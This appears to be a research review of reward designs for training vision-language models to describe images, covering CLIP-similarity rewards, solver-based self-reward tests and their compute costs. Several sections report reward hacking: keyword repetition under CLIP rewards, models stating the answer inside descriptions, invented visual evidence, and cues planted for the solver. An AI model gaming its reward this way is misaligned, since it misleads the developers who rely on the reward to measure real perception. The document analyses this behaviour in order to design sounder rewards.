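This ratio compares how often the image and text occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose 90% of captions are correct and 10% contain a mistake, whatever the image and topic. A correct caption on a given topic then has probability 0.9 × p(topic | image) for this image and 0.9 × p(topic) overall. For a mistaken caption, both factors of 0.9 become 0.1. The factor cancels from the ratio in either case, so both captions get the same score.

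Real captions do not satisfy this assumption exactly, so CLIP does detect some mistakes. But in an experiment in the same paper, a 2B model trained only to separate true captions from those of other images reached 99% accuracy at that task and became worse than before at judging responses on a standard benchmark.

CLIP is much less sensitive to errors in how things relate than to wrong nouns. In the *L-CLIPScore* tests, standard CLIP preferred a true caption to one with a wrong noun 88.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that CLIP treats a caption much like an unordered bag of words, so "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" can get nearly the same score.

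Long descriptions are also a problem because the standard text encoder accepts only 77 tokens, or about 50 to 60 ordinary words, and anything after that has no effect on the score. Li and colleagues measured the combined effect on 22,000 captions averaging 150 words. They planted errors with automatic edits, such as changing a colour or number, and compared the CLIP similarity before and after. The median fell only from 0.303 to 0.294. In 43% of the pairs, the edit lay beyond the 77-token limit, so the score did not change. Only about a quarter of the edits lowered the similarity by 0.008 or more.

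Both weaknesses help explain the results on the puzzles. A full Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so it exceeds the token limit even at one token per cell, and commas and brackets roughly double the count. An edge list written as pairs of numbers uses about five tokens per edge, so only around 15 edges fit. CLIP also represents images coarsely. A common version divides the image into 49 patches, fewer than the cells of a Sudoku grid, and compresses them into one vector. Even within these limits, training on ordinary web captions would not teach CLIP to check a list of edges against a drawing.

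Scoring each sentence separately should get around the token limit, and it gives every sentence its own weight. Wang and colleagues tried this by averaging each sentence's similarity to its best-matching frames, then averaging over the sentences. Visual grounding was 73.47, below the 74.25 for scoring the whole description. The average over the three criteria was 72.37, no better than the 72.44 without any CLIP reward. They suggest that a scene often depends on one brief event, such as a sudden change of expression, which averaging dilutes. This version also combined the frames differently, so the result does not show that scoring by sentence is itself harmful.

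### Repeated words and broken grammar

Image captioning researchers tried CLIP rewards before anyone applied them to reasoning models. Their standard reward was CIDEr, which measures how many words and short phrases a caption shares with human-written captions of the same image. Rewarding this overlap encourages generic captions. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho et al., 2022) replaced CIDEr with CLIPScore to encourage more specific ones.

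They measured specificity by giving each caption to a retrieval program, which had to find the original image among many others:

| Training reward | CIDEr score | Correct image ranked first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9 |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 42.5 |
| CLIP and CIDEr | 124.6 | 24.4 |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8 |

The retrieval program found the right image twice as often with the CLIP reward as with CIDEr, and more often than with human captions (29.5%). But it was itself a CLIP model, so it shared the reward's weaknesses. The captions also became incoherent. One caption of an airport ended "with fog outside a terminal window motion position area motionn".

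The *L-CLIPScore* study found the same collapse and describes it as reward hacking. Words for things in the image raise the similarity, and repeating them can raise it further, while articles, prepositions and sentence structure contribute little. A model trained on this score alone therefore learns to pile up visual keywords.

Cho and colleagues fixed the grammar by training CLIP's text encoder to recognize ungrammatical captions, which they made by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human captions. A small network on top of the encoder, called a grammar head, estimated the probability g that a caption was grammatical. The new reward, 2 × CLIPScore + g, removed most of the repetition and kept much of the gain in specificity. People preferred the resulting captions to those from CIDEr training in 51.0% of comparisons and preferred the CIDEr captions in 30.8%. The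 rest were ties.

The same model's captions beat those from ordinary supervised training on attributes such as colour, by 57.2% to 36.8%, but the two were nearly tied on relations between objects, at 44.6% to 44.2%. This fits the evidence that CLIP is better at recognising what is in an image than how it is arranged.

Mixing CLIP similarity with CIDEr, a reward for matching human captions, also prevents the collapse. When Li and colleagues trained a captioning model only on their compressed version of CLIP, its CIDEr score was 47.2, compared with 114.5 after training only on CIDEr. A mixture of 70% CLIP and 30% CIDEr gave 116.7, with a higher CLIP similarity than training only on CIDEr. Mixtures with 30% or 50% CLIP did about as well. But this remedy needs human captions, which a substitute reward is meant to avoid.

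Moratelli and colleagues instead retrained CLIP to recognize repetitive captions as wrong. They collected such captions from models trained with CLIP-type rewards, added them to CLIP's training batches as extra examples of wrong texts, and used the retrained CLIP as the new reward. With one image encoder, captions averaged 11.8 repeated words under the original CLIP reward, 2.7 under the retrained one and 1.4 under CIDEr. Sarto and colleagues retrained CLIP on cleaner data and on generated images and captions, and they also report fewer repetitions and grammatical errors when it is used as a reward.

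A vision-language model is less likely to collapse outright because it starts from a fluent language model, and GRPO's usual drift penalty helps to keep it fluent. But in PeBR-R1's perception stage, responses still grew steadily longer without the length term, which Chen and colleagues warn can lead to loops and redundant text. The keyword reward may have contributed, since a longer description has more chances to include each keyword.

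### Where coarse similarity is enough

CLIP has a better record when the task is to make an image fit a text. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. The reward was the CLIP similarity between a rendered image of the humanoid and a one-sentence description of the goal. In goals like these, the whole image changes as the humanoid gets closer to success, so a coarse score can guide it. The failures they saw involved known weaknesses of vision-language models, including poor spatial reasoning.

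Results for image generation are similar. *SUDER* (2025) used a CLIP reward to train image generation in Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and produces images. The model's scores on a benchmark of detailed prompts improved substantially, but its understanding of images did not improve and in places declined slightly. Because the experiment trained only image generation, it provides little evidence about CLIP as a reward for descriptions.

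Li and colleagues used CLIP to choose the best of twelve generated images for each of 160 difficult prompts. An automatic checker then tested whether the chosen image had the right objects, counts, colours and positions. A random choice passed 76.5% of the time, and CLIP's choice did 3.0 points better. A scorer trained on the generator's own successes and failures did 5.4 points better. A perfect choice would have passed 95.6% of the time.

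CLIP similarity is most likely to help as a reward for descriptions when a model ignores the image or names the wrong objects. It does little to distinguish descriptions in a group that all name the right objects and differ only in a count, a label or a relation.

### Whether newer encoders are better

Some newer encoders, such as FG-CLIP, accept longer text, which eases the token limit. Sensitivity to small errors is harder to achieve. Chen and colleagues justify their choice of FG-CLIP with examples in which a description scores higher with its own image than with another image from the same category or a different one. These examples show that FG-CLIP can match a description to the right image, but training involves scoring different descriptions of the same image, which often differ in a single detail.

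Results from other CLIP variants are not encouraging. TripletCLIP scored close to guessing when Saito and colleagues tested it on errors in machine-written captions. The compressed CLIP from the *L-CLIPScore* study improved detection of wrong nouns only from 88.7% to 90.1%, and CLIP was already strongest on nouns. Training on subtly altered captions of the same image is more promising, because it supplies comparisons that ordinary CLIP training lacks. When Li and colleagues trained a 2B model to judge responses, using altered captions instead of captions from other images raised its benchmark accuracy from 55.9% to 58.2%. That gain was small, though, and the model was a full vision-language model rather than CLIP.

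Before using an encoder as a reward, a developer can test it by taking correct descriptions from the model to be trained, changing one count, label or relation in each, and recording how often the score falls. Making these changes takes little compute. Li and colleagues generated 22,000 altered captions in ten seconds on a single processor core. If the score falls only slightly more than half the time, the encoder can't usefully rank descriptions of the same image, even if it matches descriptions to different images well.

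## Rewarding a description from which the question can be answered without the image

A wrong digit in a description barely changes its CLIP similarity to the image, but it can change the answer to a question that depends on that digit. Self-rewarding and related methods therefore check whether a solver can answer the question from the description alone. If it can, the description probably contains the facts needed to answer the question.

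### How the test works

Suppose the image is a bar chart of a shop's monthly sales, and the question asks in which month sales first passed 500. The test then has four steps:

1. The model receives the image and the question and writes several responses, each with a description, some reasoning and an answer.
2. A program cuts the description out of each response and sends it to the solver with the question. The solver does not get the image, the model's reasoning or its answer.
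3. The solver reasons from the text and gives an answer of its own. This attempt is the secondary rollout.
4. A program compares the solver's answer with the known one. The description earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

If the description lists every month's sales correctly, the solver can answer "May". If the model misreads April's 480 as 510, the solver answers "April" and the description fails. If the model writes only that sales rose during the year, the solver has to guess.

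The test needs the correct final answer to every training question but no perception labels, so nobody has to record the sales figures in the chart. An outcome reward needs the same answers, so a developer who already uses one can add the test without collecting new data.

### The model as its own solver

In Vision-SR1, the model in training is also the solver. For a question q, a description c and a known answer y, the reward is

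r_visual = 1 if f(c, q) = y, otherwise 0

where f(c, q) is the answer the model gives when it sees only c and q. The solver's prompt supplies the description and the question, and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a short answer. Li and colleagues add a small reward for following the layout, and they calculate separate advantages for the description test and the final answer.

Their 47,000 training examples are about 30% mathematics, 30% science and 40% general visual questions about charts, maps and photographs. For comparison, they retrained Vision-R1, a method that rewards only the answer and the layout, on the same data. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks:

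| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | Answer-only training | Vision-SR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 35.5 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.5 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 44.4 | 46.0 | 49.5 |

Vision-SR1 beats answer-only training by 1.5 to 3.5 points. For MiMo-VL, nearly half of the advantage comes from VisNumBench, a test of estimating quantities from images, where Vision-SR1 scored 44.6 and answer-only training scored 33.5.

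Vision-R1 does not write a separate description, so comparing it with Vision-SR1 does not fully isolate the effect of the self-reward. Li and colleagues therefore also trained the Qwen models with Vision-SR1's layout but without the self-reward or the separate advantages. The 3B model averaged 47.6 and the 7B model 50.3, so the self-reward and the separate advantages together added 1.2 and 1.9 points. More than half of the 7B gain again came from VisNumBench, where the model scored 35.7 without the self-reward. Vision-R1 reached 43.0 on that benchmark, also without a self-reward, so the 35.7 may be low partly by chance.

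On two tests of spatial reasoning and one of resistance to language shortcuts, the 7B Qwen model averaged 41.5 with Vision-SR1 and 34.8 with answer-only training. The gap was much smaller for MiMo-VL, which averaged 43.3 with Vision-SR1 and 42.1 with answer-only training.

The reward did not help on the graph-colouring puzzles. When Wu and colleagues combined it with the outcome reward, using one secondary rollout per description, Qwen3-VL-2B solved 18.4% of the puzzles and described 21.8% correctly. With the outcome reward alone, it solved 18.8% and described 22.6% correctly. Differences this small could be due to chance on 500 puzzles, but they show no sign of a benefit. Vision-SR1 may do better on ordinary questions because those questions need less reasoning, so the solver fails less often when the description is good.

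### A larger language model as the solver

In *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) present MoCA, a system that trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B and uses a separate text-only model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, as the solver. The trained model alternates between blocks of perception and reasoning instead of describing the whole image first, so it can return to a document for a detail it missed. The solver receives the question and all the perception blocks.

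The same 14B model checks answers, because many of MoCA's training questions have free-text answers that a program cannot match letter by letter. Wang and colleagues give the model a fixed procedure: identify the answer's type, extract the answer, then apply the comparison rules for that type. On 273 deliberately difficult pairs of answers, this procedure agreed with human labels 91.9% of the time, compared with 79.1% for simply asking the model whether two answers meant the same thing and 67.0% for rules based on exact matches and keywords.

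Wang and colleagues also compared the solver's verdicts with human ones. They sampled 979 sets of perception blocks, and three online workers judged each one. The workers saw the question, the correct answer and the perception text, and decided whether the text contained the facts needed to deduce the answer. The table compares their majority verdict with the solver's result:

| | People: sufficient | People: insufficient |
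|---|---|---|
| Solver answers correctly | 550 | 44 |
| Solver answers wrongly | 90 | 295 |

The solver and people agree on whether a text is sufficient in 86.3% of cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, is 0.707. The solver rejected 14% of the texts that people found sufficient and accepted 13% of those they found insufficient.

This study measures whether the text is sufficient to answer the question, but not whether it is true. The workers did not see the images, so both they and the solver would have accepted a detail the model invented if it led to the right answer. The counts give a Pearson correlation of about 0.71, which cannot be compared with the correlations from the puzzles because the descriptions there had to match the true content of the image.

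The training results are more direct evidence that the check helps perception. The table shows scores on V\*, which asks about small details in high-resolution photographs, InfoVQA, which uses infographics, and HRBench, which uses very large images:

| Training | V\* | InfoVQA | HRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 79.7 | 82.3 | 70.1 |
| Perception reward simply added | 83.1 | 84.3 | 72.5 |
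| Full MoCA | 86.6 | 87.0 | 74.2 |

Adding the perception reward at a weight of 0.3, with the outcome reward weighted at 1, raised scores by 2.0 to 3.4 points. Full MoCA also uses the solver's verdict to decide which parts of a failed response to penalize, which raised scores by another 1.7 to 3.5 points. Full MoCA beat the outcome reward alone by 2.6 to 4.2 points on three document-reading benchmarks, but the two differed by 0.6 points or less on three benchmarks that depend mostly on reasoning. A reward that improves perception should produce this pattern, although each figure appears to come from a single run.

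### Captions written without seeing the question

CapRL, an image-captioning system that *CapRL++* later extended to video, hides the question from the model that writes the description. The model sees only the image and a request to describe it. A small text-only solver, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then answers multiple-choice questions from the caption. The caption's reward is the share of correct answers:

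R(c) = (1/N) Σₖ 1[solver's answer to question k from c is correct]

The N questions are drawn at random, with replacement, from those available for the image. A program shuffles the options each time because the solver tends to favour certain positions in the list.

A larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, wrote the questions and their answers, five pairs for each image. CapRL therefore needs no human answers, but it depends on a stronger model before training starts.

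The researchers then filtered the questions with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which tried each one four times with the image and four times without, with the options in a new order each time. They kept the questions that the model usually answered correctly with the image and usually got wrong without it, which left about 75,000 images. Requiring success with the image probably also removes many faulty answers, since two models would have to make the same mistake. But the filter also discards questions about details too fine for the 3B model to see, which are the questions the captioner has the most to learn from.

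To measure the gains, the researchers gave captions to a text-only model and had it answer questions from 11 benchmarks. It averaged 39.9 with captions from the original Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 48.3 with captions from the CapRL version, the same as with captions from the 72B model. Training the 3B model with rewards from a Qwen2.5-VL-3B judge of caption quality raised the average only to 42.5.

This evaluation closely resembles the training reward, and its solver is a fine-tuned copy of the one used in training. In a second, more independent experiment, the researchers trained other vision-language models on the captions and compared them with models trained on two established caption sets for the same images. Over 12 benchmarks, the models trained on CapRL captions averaged 58.7 against 56.7 for ShareGPT4V, and 59.9 against 57.1 for DenseFusion.

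The extended version trains on 100,000 images and about 20,000 short videos. In the caption-only evaluation on video benchmarks, it raised the average for Qwen3-VL-4B from 41.2 to 47.5, above the 46.0 of a model with 235 billion parameters. The score for locating events in time rose from 10.4 to 21.4, a gain that *CapRL++* attributes to the many training questions about when something happened. The choice of questions thus strongly affects what the model learns to write down.

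### When the solver guesses

Two success rates determine how much the test reveals. Let s be the solver's success rate when the description is sufficient, and g its success rate when the description is insufficient. If a share p of the descriptions is sufficient, the solver passes a share m = ps + (1 − p)g of them. The correlation between passing and being sufficient is then

r = (s − g) √[p(1 − p) / (m(1 − m))]

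The table shows some illustrative values when half of the descriptions are sufficient:

| Case | s | g | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable solver, open question | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Capable solver, four options | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Capable solver, yes-or-no question | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Weak solver, open question | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

Moving from open questions to yes-or-no questions nearly halves the correlation, even though the solver is just as good.

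Guesses based on knowledge cause a different problem from random ones. A solver that knows bananas are yellow can say what colour the banana is whatever the description contains. If it always succeeds, every description gets the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. If it succeeds only some of the time, insufficient descriptions will sometimes score higher than sufficient ones. Science questions, which make up 30% of Vision-SR1's training data, are especially prone to this because a solver may have learned the answers from textbooks.

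Having the solver answer repeatedly with shuffled options averages out random guesses, but not a guess that it makes every time. Subtracting the solver's success rate without a description does not help either, because that rate is the same for every description in the group and cancels out. Guessable questions must therefore be removed, which CapRL does with a filter.

The CapRL researchers tested the filter by training one model on 20,000 examples whose questions had passed it and another on 20,000 whose questions had failed. The second model scored 1.1 points lower on average. The researchers suggest that the difference was small because the filter is strict and many rejected questions were only slightly guessable.

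A question whose answer a 3B model cannot guess may still be easy for a 14B model that has learned more facts. It is therefore safer to filter questions with the solver that will score the descriptions, or with a model that has learned at least as much.

### Answers inside the description

In Vision-SR1 and MoCA, the model sees the question before it describes the image, so it can work out the answer and write it into the description, where the solver only has to copy it. If it does, the description passes exactly when the model's own answer is right, so the test repeats the outcome reward and adds no information about perception.

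One of MoCA's published responses shows how this happens. The question is which of four company logos does not appear in a set of slides. The model's perception block lists three of the logos as present and AWS as missing, without describing what is on each slide, and then adds: "This means that AWS is the correct answer to the user's request." The solver would have answered "AWS" whatever the slides contained. MoCA's prompt restricts perception blocks to extracting information, but that did not prevent the model from stating the answer in one.

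The model can also invent evidence. If it guesses that a triangle has a right angle, it can report a right-angle mark that is not in the figure. A solver without the image cannot detect the error. If the guess is correct, the invented mark earns a reward and becomes more likely in future descriptions.

Deleting the answer from the description before the solver sees it fails on simple reading questions, because the answer is also the fact that the model should have read, such as the cost limit in a contract. MoCA penalizes perception text longer than 800 tokens. This discourages copying out whole documents but not stating an answer, which takes only a few words.

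Hiding the question from the captioning model works better, because a CapRL caption can then contain the answer only if it describes the relevant part of the image. But the model can't focus on what matters, so its captions grow longer and may still omit the crucial detail. This drawback seems modest on ordinary benchmarks, since the models tested by Yang and colleagues lost at most 3.4 points when they answered from descriptions written without the question. It is probably larger for dense documents, where a complete description could run to thousands of words.

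If the model needs to see the question before describing the image, a developer could test the description on a different question about the same image. Writing "the answer is AWS" in the description does not help a solver that has to say which logos appear on the second slide. This test requires several questions per image, and a good description focused on the first question might leave out what the new one needs.

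### Good descriptions that fail

A solver can have every fact it needs and still reason badly. This mostly explains the 14% failure rate in MoCA's human study, where a capable solver answered mixed questions. The problem is far worse on hard puzzles. Even after reinforcement learning, Qwen3-VL-2B solved only 31% of the graph-colouring puzzles when Wu and colleagues gave it the correct list of edges. At that rate, a reward based on a single attempt would reject about two in three correct descriptions.

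Failed reasoning can then make training discourage a correct reading of the image, as it can with the outcome reward. MoCA's extra penalty for perception would make this worse. However, its perception weight of 0.3 limits the effect, as does the outcome reward when the model's own answer is right.

One remedy is to use a solver that reasons better, which was the purpose of MoCA's 14B model. But a better solver may also know more answers already or work out facts that the description omitted, so in the formula s rises but g may rise too. The solver should be good at reasoning from the text it receives, and prompting it to answer "cannot tell" when the text is insufficient might keep g down.

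Easier questions are another remedy. CapRL gets useful rewards from a 3B solver because most of its questions ask what the image contains, such as the colour of a frisbee, so the solver only has to find the fact in the caption. A developer whose training questions require long reasoning could generate simple questions about the same images for the perception test and keep the hard ones for the outcome reward. The remaining option is to let the solver try several times, which takes more computation.

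### Details that no question tests

The solver needs only the facts that bear on the question. If a description gives the correct value for the relevant bar but the wrong title for the chart, it still passes, and training reinforces both. The error may not matter for a model that only has to answer that question, but it does matter if people will read the description, or if the habit of adding unchecked details carries over to questions whose answers depend on such details.

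Multiple-choice questions can reward guesswork by the model that writes the description. Suppose its guess that a distant car is blue has a 40% chance of being right. If the description omits the colour, the solver has to guess among four options and is right about 25% of the time. Writing "blue" raises that to 40%, provided the solver relies on the description. The reward therefore favours stating an uncertain detail as fact whenever the describing model's guess is more likely to be right than the solver's.

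The results from CapRL++ fit this account, since training led the model to say much more but did little to make its statements more reliable. On Dream-1K, a video-captioning benchmark, recall (the share of reference details that the caption includes) rose from 33.4 to 45.4, while precision (the share of the caption's statements that the references support) fell from 89.4 to 82.3. On CaReBench, another benchmark, recall for objects rose from 29.9 to 54.8 and precision fell from 80.3 to 70.6. Some of the lost precision comes from correct details that the references omit, but the researchers also acknowledge occasional hallucinations. On still images, a score for coverage rose from 59.3 to 73.7, while one for factual accuracy rose only from 79.3 to 80.5.

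Asking more than one question about each image tests more of the description but adds little measured benefit. In an experiment with 20,000 images, one question per image raised the average caption score from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions raised it to 48.5. One question is probably enough for most of the gain because the captioner does not know what it will be, and so has to describe everything that someone might ask about. This advantage disappears when the model sees the question first. The scores measure whether captions are useful for answering questions, so they would not reflect an increase in false statements elsewhere in the caption.

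CapRL++ adds a length reward, which is 1 for captions of up to 2,048 tokens and falls linearly to 0 at 3,072. Without it, captions grew throughout training until more than 30% of them were cut off at the length limit. Adding the reward shortened captions and made generation during training about 9% faster, while scores on several video benchmarks stayed about the same. The length reward limits padding, but short false statements still go unpenalized.

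Penalizing false statements directly requires comparing them with the image or with a reliable account of it. The VCap reward does this by scoring individual facts for completeness and correctness. Lu and colleagues treat the reference caption as evidence about what the image contains, so that the model does not lose credit just for saying more than the reference. A developer could combine such a reward with the solver's test, but would then need a teacher model.

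### Choosing between self-solving and a separate solver

Self-solving needs the least hardware because there is no second model to load. Li and colleagues report that 20 training steps for a 7B model on eight GPUs took about 13 hours with Vision-SR1 and 10.5 hours with standard GRPO, an increase of about a quarter. They note that an open model used as an external judge would occupy at least one GPU. So would a separate solver that does not fit in memory alongside the model being trained.

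The burden depends on the solver's size. At two bytes per parameter, CapRL's 3B solver needs about 6 GB for its weights and MoCA's 14B solver needs about 28 GB. Text-only solvers also don't have to process images. Training MoCA took about 16 hours on 16 H100 GPUs, but it already needed the 14B model to check free-text answers, so the perception test required more calls to that model but no extra hardware.

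A larger separate solver should give a less noisy reward when questions need a lot of reasoning, because it less often answers wrongly when the description is good. For questions that only require finding a fact in the description, a small model may work just as well. The experiments do not show how much the choice of solver matters, because Vision-SR1 and MoCA also differ in their training data, their layouts and the way they apply the reward.

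A separate solver stays fixed during training, so a given description is as likely to pass at the end as at the beginning, whereas in self-solving the solver improves along with the model. Vision-SR1 also trains on the solver's responses, which seems to help reasoning without images. Its 7B model scored 70.8 on MATH-500, a set of text-only mathematics problems, compared with 68.2 after answer-only training. Both scores were below the 73.4 it had before training.

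As a self-solver gets better at reasoning, it should reject fewer good descriptions. But it may also learn to guess typical answers to the training questions, or to rely on cues in its own descriptions. For example, the model could start mentioning the correct option first and learn to choose whichever option comes first. This risk is theoretical, and neither Vision-SR1 nor the puzzle experiments provide evidence of it. A fixed solver cannot learn such cues, but the model can still discover phrases that make this particular solver more likely to choose a given answer.

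A developer can detect either problem by periodically giving a sample of descriptions to a solver from a different model family. If the success rate rises with the training solver but not with the new one, the descriptions have probably adapted to the training solver instead of becoming more informative. Li and colleagues used an outside solver, Gemini 2.5 Flash, when evaluating Vision-SR1. An outside solver is still not given the image, so detecting invented details that lead to the right answer requires perception labels or a model that can check the description against the image.

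## Choosing how many rollouts to spend on each description

Averaging several secondary rollouts makes a description's score depend less on luck, as the higher correlations at N = 4 on the graph and Sudoku puzzles suggest. But each extra rollout uses computation that could go into sampling more descriptions or running a better solver.

### What averaging can do

Let q be the probability that the solver answers correctly from a given description. A single attempt earns 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the reward over many descriptions has two parts:

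V = Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]

The first part comes from real differences between descriptions, and the second from luck. Let s be the share of V that comes from real differences (not the success rate that had the same letter earlier). Averaging N independent attempts leaves the first part alone and divides the second by N, so the variance becomes V[s + (1 − s)/N]. The covariance between the reward and the correctness of the description stays the same, because luck is unrelated to correctness. The correlation therefore rises to

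r_N = r₁ √(N / (1 + (N − 1)s))

Test designers use the same formula to predict how much lengthening an exam will improve it. As N grows, r_N approaches r₁/√s, the correlation between q and correctness. This correlation can't exceed 1, so s is at least r₁².

In the earlier example with 1,000 descriptions, the 250 right ones passed 80% of the time and the 750 wrong ones 30% of the time, which gave an r₁ of 0.44. If every right description has the same 80% chance of passing and every wrong one the same 30% chance, then s equals r₁², or 0.19, and enough attempts would separate the right descriptions from the wrong ones perfectly.

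In practice, some mistakes affect the answer more than others. Suppose that 150 of the wrong descriptions contain an error that doesn't affect the answer, so they pass 80% of the time, and the other 600 pass 17.5% of the time. With one attempt per description, 225 wrong descriptions still pass on average and r₁ is still 0.44, but s is now 0.38.

| Attempts (N) | r if all wrong descriptions pass equally often | r if 150 of them have harmless errors |
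|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 0.71 |

In the second case, going from four attempts to sixteen quadruples the compute and adds only 0.07. The extra attempts measure more precisely whether the solver can get the answer, which is not quite the same as whether the description is right.

A developer can find out which case applies before training. The correlation between the results of two attempts on the same description equals s, so running the solver twice on several hundred descriptions gives an estimate of s without perception labels. Only r₁ requires labels. As with r, it is best to subtract the group means first.

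Averaging also doesn't help groups in which every description is equally wrong, at least when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If a quarter of descriptions are right, independently of the image, about 24% of groups of five contain no right one. The differences in reward within such a group are due to chance. Averaging over four attempts halves these differences, but the division scales them back up. Averaging also makes ties rarer, and a tie would have made the group harmless. With a pass rate of 30%, all five rewards are equal in 17% of these groups with one attempt per description, but in only 1.4% with four. Leaving out the division, as some versions of GRPO do, keeps the differences small.

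### Do the published correlations fit?

The formula provides a check on the figures from Wu and colleagues, who did not publish such a check themselves. Because s cannot be smaller than r₁², the correlation at N = 1 sets a ceiling on what four independent attempts can achieve:

| Puzzle and model | Reported r, N = 1 | Ceiling for N = 4 | Reported r, N = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.466 | 0.725 | 0.713 |
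| Sudoku, InternVL3.5-2B | 0.457 | 0.717 | 0.698 |
| Graph colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.658 |
| Graph colouring, InternVL3.5-2B | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.671 |

The Sudoku figures fit and are close to the ceiling. This makes sense because few errors are harmless in Sudoku, where a misread digit usually changes the solution or leaves the puzzle without one. The implied s is about 0.24, at which eight attempts would give an r of about 0.8, above the teacher reward's 0.72 to 0.75. Small errors in the two measured correlations could change this estimate considerably, so it is a reason to try N = 8 on Sudoku, not a prediction of the result.

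The graph-colouring figures do not fit. For four attempts to reach 0.658 with Qwen3-VL-2B, a single attempt would need an r of at least 0.40, not 0.32. With 2,500 independent responses, the margin of error on the 0.32 is about ±0.035, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The gap is smaller for InternVL3.5-2B, and chance is harder to rule out.

Something other than averaging must have differed between the two measurements, perhaps the descriptions, the sampling settings or the rules for checking answers. The paper describes the N = 4 reward as a plain average over four attempts, which does not explain the jump. The guide to Wu and colleagues' code doesn't explain it either, because it lists the teacher reward and the correlation test for the outcome reward but not the self-reward with four attempts.

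The discrepancy affects the comparison with the outcome reward, which had an r of 0.348 for one model and 0.407 for the other on graph colouring. A single secondary rollout was reported as slightly worse than the outcome reward for both models, but it should have done slightly better if the N = 4 figures are right. If the N = 1 figures are right instead, four attempts are less useful than they appear.

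The reported training runs used only N = 1, so we can't choose N from their results. On graph colouring, Qwen3-VL-2B described 21.8% of the puzzles correctly after training with the self-reward and 25.0% with the teacher reward. If perception accuracy rises linearly with r, four attempts at the reported 0.658 would raise the self-reward result to about 23.5%. Detecting that 1.7-point gain would take around 5,000 test puzzles instead of 500, and several training runs, since results also vary between runs.

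*CapRL++* offers some evidence on training with a larger N. Its captioner improved as the number of questions drawn per caption rose, then levelled off between four and eight. The captioning system CapRL varies the questions as well as repeating the attempts. An error that is harmless for one question may matter for another, so its ceiling should be higher than for four attempts at the same question.

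### The bill for one training run

A run of 100 steps with 128 images per step, the size Wu and colleagues used with Qwen3-VL-2B, produces 64,000 descriptions to score if each image gets five. The table assumes 1,000 tokens for an image, 100 for the question and instructions, 200 for a description, 800 for a solver's response and 300 for a teacher's reference. These lengths are only illustrative, and a developer should replace them with measured ones.

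| Reward | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 64,000 | under 5 million, plus the images | none |
| Self-reward, N = 1 | 64,000 | 19 million | 51 million |
| Self-reward, N = 4 | 256,000 | 77 million | 205 million |
| Teacher as judge | 64,000 | 83 million | under 1 million |
| Teacher references | at most 12,800 | 14 million | 4 million |

At the speed measured in the *L-CLIPScore* tests, CLIP would score all 64,000 descriptions in about two minutes on one consumer graphics card.

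Writing tokens takes much longer than reading them because a model generates them one at a time, so the self-reward takes longer than you would expect from its number of calls. With these lengths, the model generates 64 million tokens in the training run itself, so four secondary rollouts per description add more than three times as much text as the responses they score. A judge reads a lot but may write only one word, though each token usually takes more compute because the judge is normally a larger model.

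Only the number of references does not grow with the number of descriptions. The teacher describes each image once, and every later description of that image can use the result. A developer who makes five training runs to tune the settings needs 320,000 judge calls but still only 12,800 references. Even fewer references may be needed when several questions share an image. For such datasets, *PaLMR* (2026) has Gemini 2.5 Flash list the objects, attributes and relationships in an image without seeing any question, so the same reference can be used for every question about that image.

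Each description must still be compared with the reference. For an edge list or a set of keywords, a program can do this with almost no compute. Free text needs another model as the judge, and *PaLMR* uses Qwen3-30B-A3B. This again requires 64,000 calls, although a judge with a written reference doesn't need the image.

In Li and colleagues' timings, Vision-SR1 takes 13 hours with one secondary rollout per description and 10.5 hours without it, an overhead of 24%, or about one extra GPU-hour per step. The paper gives the overhead as "10-15%" in one place and "roughly 20%" in another, both lower than its timings imply.

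If every further attempt took as long as the first, four attempts would add 10 hours to the 10.5 and nearly double the training time. The actual increase is probably somewhat smaller, because part of the 2.5 hours added by the first attempt is spent training on the solver's responses, which isn't necessary for attempts used only for scoring. All the attempts on a description also start from the same text, which the hardware needs to process only once. On puzzles such as graph colouring, each attempt could add more time, since nearly the whole response is reasoning that the solver has to repeat.

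Li and colleagues present self-rewarding as more efficient than an outside judge. They warn that calls to a proprietary model can quickly hit rate limits and more than double the cost of training, but they did not time either a proprietary or a local judge. Using one of eight GPUs for a local judge would lengthen training by about 14% if the work divides evenly, compared with the 24% they measured for self-rewarding. A local judge could therefore be faster if it needs only one GPU and keeps up with the other seven. Rate limits also would not slow training if the references were written beforehand.

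### More attempts or more descriptions

A larger group gives GRPO more descriptions to compare, while more secondary rollouts per description give each one a more reliable score. To weigh the two, let c be the compute for one secondary rollout as a fraction of the compute for sampling and training on one full response. The Vision-SR1 timings suggest that c is about 0.24. A group of G descriptions with N secondary rollouts each uses G(1 + cN) times the compute of one full response.

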